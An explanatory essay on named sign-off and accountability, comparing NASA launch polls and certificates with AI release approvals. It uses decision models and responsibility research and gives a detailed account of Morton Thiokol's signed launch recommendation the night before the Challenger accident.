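# Named sign-off and personal accountability in space launch and AI release decisions

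## What a named sign-off is and how it could change a decision

A named sign-off is an approval that an identified person must give, either in writing or spoken on a record, before a decision may go ahead. For decades, each person on a list has had to say "go" before a space launch. More recently, some AI companies have adopted rules requiring the chief executive or another named officer to approve risk assessments or the release of a new model. Auditing, finance and surgery have their own versions.

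Defenders of named sign-off argue that people take more care over something that carries their name, and that everybody knows who has to answer for it if it goes wrong. Only the first argument is about the quality of decisions. A sign-off that changed no decisions could still identify someone to blame afterward, and it might look like a serious safeguard to outsiders.

### Polls, certificates and executive approvals

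Before a launch, each responsible station answers "go" or "no go" aloud in a roll call known as the go/no-go poll. A NASA policy directive places the final poll about five minutes before liftoff, and everyone polled must answer "go" before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, can begin.

Written sign-off is part of the flight readiness review, the formal meeting before a flight at which managers and contractors state whether their part is ready. They sign that statement on a certificate of flight readiness. For launches under the same directive, NASA holds the review about three days before liftoff, and officials sign the certificate at a final meeting no later than the day before liftoff. For Artemis II, a test flight around the Moon with four astronauts, NASA's associate administrator Amit Kshatriya signed on 12 March 2026, after the review had closed, and NASA (2026) published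 a photograph of him signing.

AI companies use executive approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its safety framework, the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the RSO together approve the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of those risks, and make the final decisions on the plans that depend on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of company leaders that recommends safeguards and release decisions to the company's leadership. A release decision is the decision to make a model available, inside the company or to the public.

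Launches also depend on launch commit criteria, written limits on conditions such as temperature or wind that must be met for a countdown to continue. NASA set weather limits for Artemis II that it describes as broadly conservative, and left the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, to judge any hazard outside them. NASA says her job includes announcing the final "go". A named sign-off could matter most in decisions the written limits don't settle, because those depend on personal judgment.

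### Five things a sign-off can do

A named sign-off can make the signer check the evidence more carefully. An official who knows her name will be on the certificate may reread the test data, or send back a summary she would otherwise have accepted.

A named sign-off can also draw out information that somebody in the room already has. An engineer with a half-formed doubt can stay quiet in an open discussion, but in a poll the engineer is asked directly, and the countdown stops if there is no answer. The people who decide then learn of the doubt, even though nobody's judgment has improved. Similarly, bad news reaches them when staff know whom to tell.

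A rule that every station must say "go" also gives each station the authority to stop the countdown, which prevents an argument over who has that authority once the countdown is under way.

The signature also leaves a record that investigators and later managers can use, and it identifies someone to blame. Both effects come after the decision, so they can change it only if the signer thinks about them beforehand, which a signer in a hurry may not do. None of the five effects guarantees the others. On the night before the Challenger accident of January 1986, the booster maker Morton Thiokol signed a recommendation to launch. The signed recommendation settled who had approved what and left a clear record, but it did not prevent the launch.

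### Better judgment or more caution

Two quantities help test whether a named sign-off improves decisions. Discrimination is how well a decision-maker tells dangerous cases from safe ones, and the decision threshold is how much apparent danger it takes before they say no. A sign-off improves judgment if it raises discrimination, meaning that on the same cases the signer stops more dangerous ones without stopping more safe ones, or stops fewer safe ones while catching as many dangerous ones as before. If the signer says no more often but is no better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, only the threshold has changed.

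In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. A reviewer whose name appears nowhere stops 10 of the dangerous cases and 49 of the safe ones. Putting the reviewer's name on the decision could lead to two different results.

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases stopped (of 20) | Safe cases stopped (of 980) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 10 | 49 | 1.64 |
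| Named, more cautious | 14 | about 128 | 1.64 |
| Named, sharper | 14 | 49 | 2.17 |

The figure of 128 comes from signal detection theory, the standard way of pulling the two quantities apart. Each case gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Impressions of safe cases scatter in a bell curve, impressions of dangerous cases scatter in an equally wide bell curve higher up the scale, and the reviewer says no to everything above the threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the measure of discrimination:

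d′ = z(share of dangerous cases stopped) − z(share of safe cases stopped)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The unnamed reviewer stops 50% and 5%, which gives 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. A reviewer who wants to stop 70% of the dangerous cases with the same d′ has to lower the threshold until about 13% of the safe cases fall on the wrong side of it too, and 13% of 980 is roughly 128.

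The two named reviewers are equal if we count only disasters, since each lets through six dangerous cases, compared with ten for the unnamed reviewer. The cautious reviewer catches four more dangerous cases than the unnamed one but also makes about 79 more needless stops, or some 20 delays for each disaster averted. That is worthwhile if a disaster is worse than 20 delays, as the loss of a crew surely is. But an agency could get much the same result without a sign-off by tightening its launch commit criteria. The last row of the table shows the distinctive benefit that a named sign-off could offer.

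These rows are hard to tell apart in practice. When someone stops a launch, we can rarely find out whether it would have ended badly, so the count of safe cases stopped is usually missing. Disasters are also too rare to give a reliable comparison. Over 135 decisions, the number of Space Shuttle flights, the unnamed reviewer would miss 1.35 dangerous cases on average and either named reviewer about 0.8. Random variation would easily hide that difference. Laboratory experiments can measure both columns because the experimenter knows the right answers.

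### A small incentive model

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what might move a signer from one row to another. It treats the signer as someone who weighs only what they personally stand to lose, which is unfair to most engineers and executives.

Let p be the chance of disaster as the signer believes it to be, b the chance that blame for a disaster reaches this signer, L what the signer then loses, and c what a delay costs the signer. The signer approves when

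p × b × L < c

or, put another way, accepts any risk below c / (b × L). Set L at 500 and c at 5. A sole signer, whom blame is certain to reach (b = 1), accepts risks up to 5/500, or 1%. One of ten people who share the blame equally (b = 0.1) accepts risks up to 5/50, or 10%. The rocket, the data and the signer's opinion of them are the same in both cases.

That changes only the threshold. Sign-off can also change how well the signer tells dangerous cases from safe ones, if the signer can choose whether to study them. Suppose a signer who doesn't study the cases knows only that 2% are dangerous, and one who does judges as well as the sharper reviewer in the table. Without studying, a sole signer does best to refuse all 1,000 cases, because 2% is over the 1% limit. At 5 per delay, the loss is 5,000. Studying reduces it by 1,685, to 3,315, made up of 315 for 63 delays and 3,000 for six missed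 disasters. Without studying, one of ten signers does best to approve everything, with an expected loss of 20 × 50 = 1,000. Studying reduces that by 385, to 315 + 300 = 615. The sole signer therefore gains more than four times as much from studying.

These assumptions support using a named sign-off, but the argument depends on b being close to 1, L being large enough to matter, and c being neither trivial nor overwhelming. Each of these conditions can fail.

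### When many people share the responsibility

The best-known evidence on shared responsibility comes from a psychology experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom with recorded voices they believed were other students. One of the voices then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that they alone had heard it, 85% reported it before the voice cut off, about two minutes in. The share fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The samples were small, with only thirteen students who thought they were the sole listener and thirteen who thought there were four others, but the differences were too large to attribute to chance. Students in the larger groups said that they had been aware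 of the others but that this had not affected what they did, which is a reason for caution when officials say that a long list of co-signers does not affect them.

Darley and Latané called this the diffusion of responsibility and distinguished three possible causes. Everyone present shares the duty to act, everyone shares the blame for not acting, and each person can assume that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. Only the sharing of blame corresponds to b in the model. A signer who is indifferent to punishment could still check less carefully because nine other people are checking.

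Summaries of the experiment tend to leave out the chance that at least one observer reports, which is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ if each of n observers reports with probability P. With the shares above, this comes to 85% for one observer, 86% for two and 84% for five. Larger groups were therefore about as likely to produce a report by the end of the seizure, but they took longer. At 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having acted, while a group of five had none. In a launch poll, a single "no go" is enough to stop the count, but adding stations mostly doesn't compensate for less vigilance at each one, because the stations watch different hazards. The weather officer cannot vouch for the engines, so if the one station that could have seen a problem relaxes, the others cannot catch it.

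In economics, Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) reaches a related conclusion about people who produce something together when nobody can observe who contributed what. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lays out the proof. When everyone is working at the efficient level, a member who slackens slightly saves effort worth about ε, the value of the output the team loses. To deter that member, the pay rule must take away at least ε whenever output falls by ε. Since nobody knows who slackened, the rule must take at least ε from each of the n members, or at least nε in all. But the team has only ε less to divide. No rule can both deter slackening and share out exactly what the team produces, unless n is 1.

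Holmström's solution is to let money leave the team. Each member gets a bonus if the output reaches the target, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that this may not work when members dislike risk. He examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them. Signatures are a milder remedy. If each manager certifies one part of the vehicle, investigators can at least find out who approved the part that failed. They still cannot observe how carefully that person checked it, so the signature removes only some of the anonymity on which Holmström's result depends.

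An organisation may not punish everyone when a team fails. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a boss who does not want to blame people for failures they did not cause. In the model, at most one team member can be truly responsible for a failure, meaning that this person was expected to bring about success and did not. The boss sees only the result and cannot tell who that was, so the boss blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. No member bears even a tenth of the responsibility, so b falls to zero and a signer in the model above approves any risk.

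Naming one person solves the problem in Li and Schnedler's model only if the boss cannot blame anyone else, a condition that organisations may find hard to meet. If the boss can still blame other members afterwards, the announcement that one person is responsible is not credible, and the members go back to waiting for each other. Their main results also assume that effort reliably produces success. Where luck plays a part, the boss has to accept that the named person will sometimes be blamed for a failure that was nobody's fault, and the scheme works only if luck does not play too large a part. That assumption fits a rare disaster in a new technology poorly. Two approvers, such as a chief executive and an RSO, are already a team in this sense.

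So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a phrase from Thompson (1980), *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to claim such gaps in responsibility. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. A launch poll deliberately fragments responsibility by having each station answer for its own system. Unless someone such as the launch director answers for the whole, the danger is that no one is responsible for interactions between systems.

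In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) criticizes the usual excuses people make when many hands contributed to a harm. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, because each replacement could say the same and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive cannot plead ignorance of the particular mistake a drilling crew made if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely when everyone had strong reasons to hurry. Yet Thompson concedes that, after a great oil spill or a financial crisis, the sum of every individual's fault is still smaller than the harm.

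### Harms larger than any penalty

The same mismatch occurs with punishment. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that could cause more damage than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million. Such parties engage in too much risky activity and take too little care.

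In the model, this caps L. Suppose society would lose 50,000 from a disaster and 50 from a delay, in the same invented units. It should then refuse any risk above 0.1%. The sole signer, who would personally lose 500 from a disaster and 5 from a delay, still accepts risks up to 1%, ten times as much, and no board or court can take more than the signer has. The gap grows with the harm to society. Anthropic's policy covers, among other things, AI systems that could help produce weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, which is far more harm than any signer's loss of salary, reputation or liberty could match.

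Shavell found a partial solution that matters for designing a sign-off, and it depends on what the signer is accountable for. Under outcome accountability, others judge the signer by how the decision turned out. Under process accountability, the signer has to justify how she reached it. The legal parallels are strict liability, where anyone who causes an accident pays, and negligence, where only those who took too little care pay. To illustrate the difference with an invented case, suppose a thorough check costs the signer 3 and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would do 500 of harm, so the check prevents an expected 5 of harm and is worth making, but the signer has only 200 to lose.

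- Under strict liability she expects to lose 4 if she skips the check (2% of 200) and 5 if she makes it (3 plus 1% of 200). She skips it.
- Under negligence she still expects to lose 4 if she skips it, but only 3 if she makes it, because proper care frees her from liability altogether. She makes it.

So a penalty far smaller than the harm can still be enough to secure good work, provided that it depends on how well the work was done. This only works if someone can recognise proper care. Courts have long experience of what a careful driver does, but people may disagree about the standard of care for a novel rocket or an AI model whose abilities surprise its makers.

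Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, weighed two other remedies: barring parties with few assets from the dangerous activity, and requiring everyone to insure. Insurance makes clients more careful when the insurer can observe their level of care, and less careful when it can't. A company that promises to cover an executive's legal costs acts as the insurer, so whether signing still does much to make the executive careful depends on how closely the company monitors them.

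### Refusals that protect the signer

Raising the stakes can also go wrong in the other direction, by leading the signer to refuse cases without reading them. If the penalty in the example of the sole signer and the 1,000 cases is ten times larger, L is 5,000. Refusing everything still means a loss of 5,000 from delays. If the signer studies the cases as well as the sharper reviewer does, the loss is 315 from delays plus 30,000 from the six misses. The signer's best course is therefore to refuse every case unread. The signer had a reason to look harder when the penalty was 500, but no longer does, because no examination the signer can make will bring the risk below the new limit of 0.1%.

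Few people could refuse a thousand launches and keep their job, so in practice c rises with each refusal and makes another less likely. But c measures only the signer's own loss from a delay, which may be very different from everyone else's. A safety officer with no share in the mission's success loses little by waiting and will lean toward refusing, while a chief executive who expects a competitor's release next week stands to lose a great deal and will lean toward approving. The same sign-off with the same penalty can therefore lead to needless refusals from one and reckless approvals from the other, which is a reason to consider who signs before considering whether a named signer is required.

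Signers can also protect themselves without refusing to sign, by asking for more documents than they will read or by arranging not to hear certain things. Thompson's rule that deliberate ignorance is no excuse counters the second tactic only if investigators can later show that the ignorance was deliberate. A sign-off meant to bring out information can therefore lead people to withhold it from the signer.

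### The case for one accountable person

Many of these difficulties apply more to long lists of signers than to a single one. The students who acted quickly were those who believed they were alone. The sole signer in the model has the strongest reason to study the evidence, as long as the penalty stays moderate. Rasmusen opened his article with Mark Twain's remark that on the French railways somebody has to hang for an accident, which makes some sense if that person could have prevented it.

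A single accountable person also helps in ways that have little to do with fear. In Li and Schnedler's account, the named member becomes a leader who moves first and asks the others for what she needs, and they respond. Someone who must answer for the whole vehicle has a reason to ask the question that falls between two departments, and the standing to insist on a reply. This directly addresses fragmented responsibility, and it could raise discrimination rather than just lower the threshold.

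The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson thinks this made its report less useful to later officials, because who did what is part of how a failure happened. He proposes that organisations designate particular people as overseers, who would watch for faults in how the organisation works and get them corrected. If overseers neglected that duty, everyone would know whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to the eventual disaster. Making an overseer answerable for a task that one person can really perform is fairer than asking anyone to answer for an entire catastrophe, and closer to process accountability.

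He says the role requires both independence and knowledge, and admits that the two are hard to combine. The people who know most about an organisation's weak points usually learned about them inside it, from colleagues who trust them, and are seldom free of its pressures. The contractor who built a rocket motor, for example, knows its seals better than anyone at the agency that buys it, but also needs to keep the agency as a customer.

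## Thiokol's signed reversal on the night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA planned to launch at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The company's customer was NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. By 10:30 p.m. Eastern time the night before the launch, Thiokol had recommended against launching in the cold that forecasters expected. At 11:45 p.m. one of its vice presidents faxed NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the boosters.

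Most of what we know about the evening comes from participants' testimony in February 1986 to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission. NASA had not recorded the calls, the witnesses already knew how the flight had ended, and their accounts conflict on several points, including who asked for the written statement.

### The forecast and the engineers' charts

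Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the rings into the gap between the metal parts. Within a fraction of a second, the same pressure flexed the joint and widened the gap, so the rings had to seal it quickly. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings. Marshall had imposed a launch restriction because of the damage, then repeatedly waived it.

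NASA scrubbed Challenger's launch at 12:36 p.m. on the 27th because of crosswinds. Managers then asked the contractors whether they saw any obstacle to launching the next morning, and nobody mentioned the O-rings. When the forecast reached Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling, an engineering manager, called a meeting. At about 4 p.m. he telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center. Ebeling had heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F. McDonald obtained a newer forecast, with a low of 22°F and 26°F at launch time, and asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature. He told the commission that he had wanted an engineering decision, not one made by program managers.

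Two Marshall managers came away from a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of the shuttle projects office, heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston, who was next up in the launch decision chain. Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to.

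The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., half an hour late because Thiokol's charts were still coming through the fax machine. About thirty people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading experts on the seals, focused on a January 1985 flight, the coldest so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left coal-black soot over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

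One of his charts showed why a delay of a few hundredths of a second mattered. For the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the second O-ring could probably still seal the joint if the first one failed. This became less likely from 170 to 330 milliseconds, and after 330 the second ring would probably be useless because the joint had flexed. If cold made the first ring slow to seat, it might still be eroding when the second could no longer seal. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at 29°F at launch, 24 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

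The data had obvious weaknesses. Gas had also passed the first ring on a flight in October 1985 at 75°F, although Boisjoly said it had left much less soot. Four motors test-fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F had not leaked. The engineers discounted those tests because workers had gone inside and filled holes in the protective putty by hand, which they couldn't do in a booster ready for flight. Two small-scale tests at 30°F had shown no leak either, but the test rig's gap did not open as a real joint's does. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, then gave Thiokol's recommendation, which was not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

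### Marshall's objections

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for Marshall and was at Kennedy that night, asked Joseph Kilminster for his recommendation. Kilminster was Thiokol's vice president for booster programs and normally gave Mulloy such recommendations. He said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. A named person with the authority to speak for Thiokol had now answered "no go".

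Mulloy disagreed with the engineers. He thought the data did not link the leaks to temperature, and that even if the first ring failed, the second was in position to seal. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. The best-known version of this complaint is "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context. He believed only the people with him at Kennedy had heard them.

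George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was appalled by the recommendation, though he testified that he was "somewhat appalled", and only by how Thiokol had interpreted some of the data. He also said that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, which in effect gave the company a veto. When Rogers later asked, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge in Utah, said he had realised that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision to launch.

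McDonald then said that cold was bad for both rings but worse for the first, because the leak test before launch pushed the first ring to the wrong side of its groove and the second to the right side. Hardy heard this as partial support for launching. Mason told the commission that the remark was the main reason Thiokol wanted a private discussion. McDonald denied that he had been supporting the launch and said he had wanted people to consider the difference between the rings when they chose a minimum temperature. At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

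### Thirty minutes off the line

The caucus in Utah lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, Mason opened it by saying a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, walked up the table, put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

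Mason did not dispute the remark when the commission asked him about it. He said the data could not establish how fast a cold O-ring would move, so the decision required judgment rather than calculation. Rogers asked whether the remark had been meant to pressure a subordinate into changing his mind. Mason said he hoped not, but conceded that someone could interpret it that way.

He gave two technical reasons for the reversal. The erosion on the January 1985 flight had been 0.038 inches deep, while O-rings in tests had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut away, more than three times as much. If the first ring failed, the second was already in place. Mason said that the erosion tests had not come across clearly earlier in the evening. But both arguments depended on one of the rings seating before the joint flexed, and nobody had measured how long that would take at 29°F. Richard Feynman, the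 physicist on the commission, asked Mason how a ring that had eroded a third of the way on one flight could show that the next would not erode three times as far. Mason answered that they had finally had to make that judgment.

Four managers made the decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran Thiokol's space division. They did not poll the engineers. Mason said the managers already knew the engineers would not be unanimous and had heard what everyone thought.

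The testimony does not make clear how the engineers were divided. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. Lund guessed that five or six had been on each side. Thompson was sure that none of his staff of about 25 would have opposed his view, but Mason said that most of them had not known there was an issue. On 14 February Feynman asked Lund for the names of his four best seal experts and went through them in front of the commission. Boisjoly and Thompson had opposed the launch. Lund said that a third, Jack Kapp, had told him afterward that he would have made the same decision as Lund. Nobody knew what the fourth thought. Everyone in the room already knew Boisjoly's opinion, but a poll would have taken only a minute or two and given Thiokol a count to pass on to NASA.

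### The request for a signed statement

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the reasons for launching from handwritten notes and said the company recommended going ahead. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mason recalled that someone also asked Lund, Wiggins and Kilminster individually whether they agreed, though Mulloy and Hardy described only Reinartz's general question. Mason did not tell NASA that the engineers were divided. He assumed people on the call had inferred this from the earlier discussion.

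NASA then wanted the recommendation in writing. According to the commission's report, Hardy asked for it, but Mulloy testified that he had asked Kilminster for a copy of his "flight readiness rationale and recommendation". McDonald thought the request came from Hardy, or possibly Mulloy, and was certain that it included a signature.

As Thiokol's senior man at the Cape, McDonald expected to have to sign the statement. He told Mulloy that he would not, and that it would have to come from the plant. Kilminster said he would send it that night. Some newspapers reported that Kilminster, who was McDonald's supervisor, had overruled him. McDonald corrected this before the commission, saying he had chosen not to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who had all the data. Mulloy testified that he knew nothing of anyone asking McDonald to sign. The two accounts are compatible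 if McDonald refused before anyone could ask him.

McDonald kept arguing while they waited for the fax. He told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch if he were launch director, because of the cold O-rings, the heavy seas driving the booster recovery ships toward shore, and the ice on the launch pad. They replied that these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice, but not the O-rings. McDonald, who had gone to look for the fax, returned mid-call and assumed they had already covered the O-rings. The bystanders in Darley and Latané's study may likewise have assumed that someone else had already acted.

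### The telefax, line by line

The one-page fax was headed as Thiokol's assessment of the temperature concern. Mulloy read it aloud to the commission on 14 February. The table paraphrases each statement in order, alongside what witnesses told the commission.

| Statement | Effect | What witnesses said |
|---|---|---|
| The O-rings will be 20°F colder than in January 1985 | Concedes danger | Kilminster said the figure should have been 25 |
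| Temperature data are not conclusive for predicting a leak past the first ring | Could support either decision | Lund had recommended against launching on the same data |
| Colder O-rings will be harder | Concedes danger | Hardness rose from 77 at 70°F to 96 at 10°F in Thiokol's tests |
| Harder O-rings will take longer to seat | Concedes danger | Thiokol did not know how much longer |
| More gas may pass the first ring before it seats | Concedes danger | The January 1985 flight already had the worst such leak |
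| The ring can tolerate three times the erosion seen on that flight | Reassures | The tests did not use a moving joint |
| If the first ring does not seat, the second will | Reassures | NASA's list of critical parts did not allow anyone to count on the second ring |
| Pressure will reach the second ring before the metal parts rotate | Reassures | Thompson said the second ring stopped working after 100 to 125 milliseconds |
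| The leak test has already put the second ring on its sealing side | Reassures | McDonald had made this point, but said that cold slowed both rings |
| Thiokol recommends launching on 28 January | Approves | The managers had set no minimum temperature |
| The boosters will not differ significantly from those of January 1985 | Reassures | Lund's charts had made nearly the same comparison before he recommended against launching |

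Kilminster signed a statement that included most of the physical reasoning behind Boisjoly's objection, namely that the O-rings would be colder, harder and slower, and that more gas might get through. The case for launching rested on the erosion margin and on an unqualified assurance that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, challenged Mason on that assurance. NASA classed the first ring as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Mason replied that the classification reflected what happened after the joint flexed, and that the second ring did provide a backup for the first 160 milliseconds. Thompson, who had opposed the launch, also thought that the second ring worked at first, though for a shorter time. The fax gives no time limit for the assurance, which was roughly right for a little over a tenth of a second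 and unreliable after that. Joseph Sutter, another commission member, said after two hours of testimony that he still did not understand whether anybody had considered the second ring effective.

The last line of the fax is an odd reassurance, since the boosters of January 1985 were the ones that had frightened the engineers. When Sutter saw a similar line in Lund's charts, he said he would conclude from it that they shouldn't fly.

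Kilminster presented the findings as an "engineering assessment". Boisjoly disagreed with some of them, had no part in the final wording and did not see it until the next day. The fax does not mention him, Thompson or the 53°F limit that Lund had recommended two hours earlier. Kilminster's signature certified only that Thiokol, having considered the effects of cold, recommended a launch on 28 January, not that anyone had shown the joint to be safe at 29°F or that the engineers agreed. The commission captioned its copy of the fax as the company's "final position", but a reader with only that page would not have known there had been an earlier one.

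### Whether Thiokol normally signed so late

Kilminster had already signed Thiokol's certification that the boosters were ready on 9 January. On 15 January, the day of the flight readiness review, he and Mulloy signed an endorsement. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in either document or anywhere in the several inches of paper that the reviews for this flight produced.

After the formal reviews, contractors normally answered aloud. McDonald described a meeting held the day before a launch, at which a senior NASA official polled the contractors and either he or Kilminster answered for Thiokol. He said they dealt orally with anything that came up later. He could not remember ever being asked to sign such a statement and did not believe Kilminster had been asked to either. He told the commission that he did not consider the request normal, but he also said he wasn't sure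 what the normal procedure was.

Mulloy said that it would have been unusual for McDonald to sign, because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. That explains why the signature came from Utah, but it does not show whether Marshall normally asked for a signed document at eleven at night. There may have been no normal procedure for this situation, since Mason could not recall another time when Thiokol had advised against a launch and NASA had wanted to proceed.

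NASA's managers said little about what the statement was for. Mulloy's phrase suggests that he saw it as ordinary readiness paperwork. Neither he nor Hardy said that Marshall wanted protection in case the launch went wrong, though the lateness of the request fits that explanation. Asking a contractor who has just reversed its advice to write down its reasons is also sensible engineering practice, provided somebody checks them. When a member of the commission questioned the fax's temperature figure on 14 February, Mulloy asked whether it was an error and said he had worked from that chart. He had apparently not noticed the mistake in more than two weeks.

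### Who had to prove what

Lund had the hardest change of mind to explain. He told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening, without quite noticing, he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and couldn't. Boisjoly and McDonald also said that the usual burden of proof had been reversed.

The three accounts are not entirely independent. The astronaut Robert Crippen suggested the reversal at the 14 February hearing, before Boisjoly gave his main testimony, and Boisjoly and McDonald both later said he had described it accurately. Hardy, however, called the discussion no different from many earlier ones about flight readiness. Mason felt some pressure but considered it normal, because NASA tested whatever position Thiokol took. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider and pointed out that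 Thiokol had asked for the caucus.

The fax is better evidence than anyone's memory of the tone, because Kilminster wrote it before the accident. It describes the temperature data as inconclusive and recommends launching. If Thiokol had been required to show that the boosters were safe, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, and Lund had treated the same data that way earlier in the evening. The recommendation depended on who had to prove his case, because Boisjoly could not prove that the joint would fail and Mason could not prove that it would hold.

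The January certificates may have helped to shift that burden. The boosters were already certified as fit to fly, and the launch commit criteria set no temperature limit for the joint. Anyone who wanted to stop the launch therefore had to overturn an approval that Kilminster and Mulloy had both signed. This helps explain Mulloy's complaint about a new criterion on the eve of launch. Reinartz, too, justified not telling Aldrich by saying that nothing had violated the written requirements.

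The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason rejected this, saying that the caucus had discussed only flight safety, not the schedule, and that NASA's request to reassess was not a major factor. Motives are hard to establish from testimony given after a disaster. But Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, and a customer can influence a contractor in this way without giving an order.

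### One refusal and one signature

McDonald's refusal is the best evidence from that night that having to sign a decision can make a person weigh it more carefully. He had been on the call when Reinartz asked for comments, and by Mulloy's and Hardy's accounts nobody objected. Minutes later, when he thought his own name would be on the decision, he refused to sign. He also told the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified temperature range.

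That remark sounds like the effect of personal accountability, but its timing is uncertain. On 14 February McDonald placed it during the caucus, before Thiokol had reversed itself and before anyone had asked for a signature. On 25 February he placed it afterward, as the commission's chronology does. Either way, he had been worried since the afternoon, so the prospect of signing did not cause his doubts, although it may have made him act on them. His job at the Cape was to answer for Thiokol in the launch polls, and that responsibility could have had the same effect without any fax.

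His refusal did not hold up the launch, because Kilminster was authorised to sign and usually did. Nobody had to break a rule or find a compliant official. The weakness was that either man's signature was enough. Suppose two reviewers judge each case independently, and each, like the unnamed reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example, stops 10 of 20 dangerous cases and 49 of 980 safe ones. If one signature is enough, a case stops only when both refuse, so they stop 5 dangerous cases and about 2 safe ones. If both must sign, they stop 15 dangerous cases and about 96 safe ones. Requiring both signatures causes more needless delays, but it lets one person's refusal stop a case. Colleagues at the same company who see the same charts are hardly independent, so the real difference would be smaller.

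Kilminster had declined to recommend a launch earlier in the evening because the engineers advised against it. When Lund, the head of engineering, changed his position, Kilminster no longer had that reason, at least formally. If Kilminster was following Lund both times, Lund's judgment mattered most, but Lund's name is not on the fax.

### What the signature added

Hardy had said he would not launch without Thiokol's agreement. Kilminster gave it aloud at about 11 p.m., and Thiokol faxed a written copy some 45 minutes later. There is no sign in the testimony that putting the approval in writing led anyone at Thiokol to reconsider.

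Kilminster's signature gave William Lucas, the director of Marshall, a reason to regard the temperature question as closed. At about 5 a.m. Lucas asked Mulloy and Reinartz how they had settled the matter, and they told him that Thiokol and Marshall agreed there was no problem. He saw a copy of the signed fax. He knew by then that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked why he had not been concerned enough to tell Aldrich or Jesse Moore, the NASA associate administrator at the top of the launch decision chain. Lucas answered that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be significant. He might have kept quiet even without the fax, since he also said that Aldrich was outside his reporting channel. He said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight "almost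 to a man," as Rogers put it to him.

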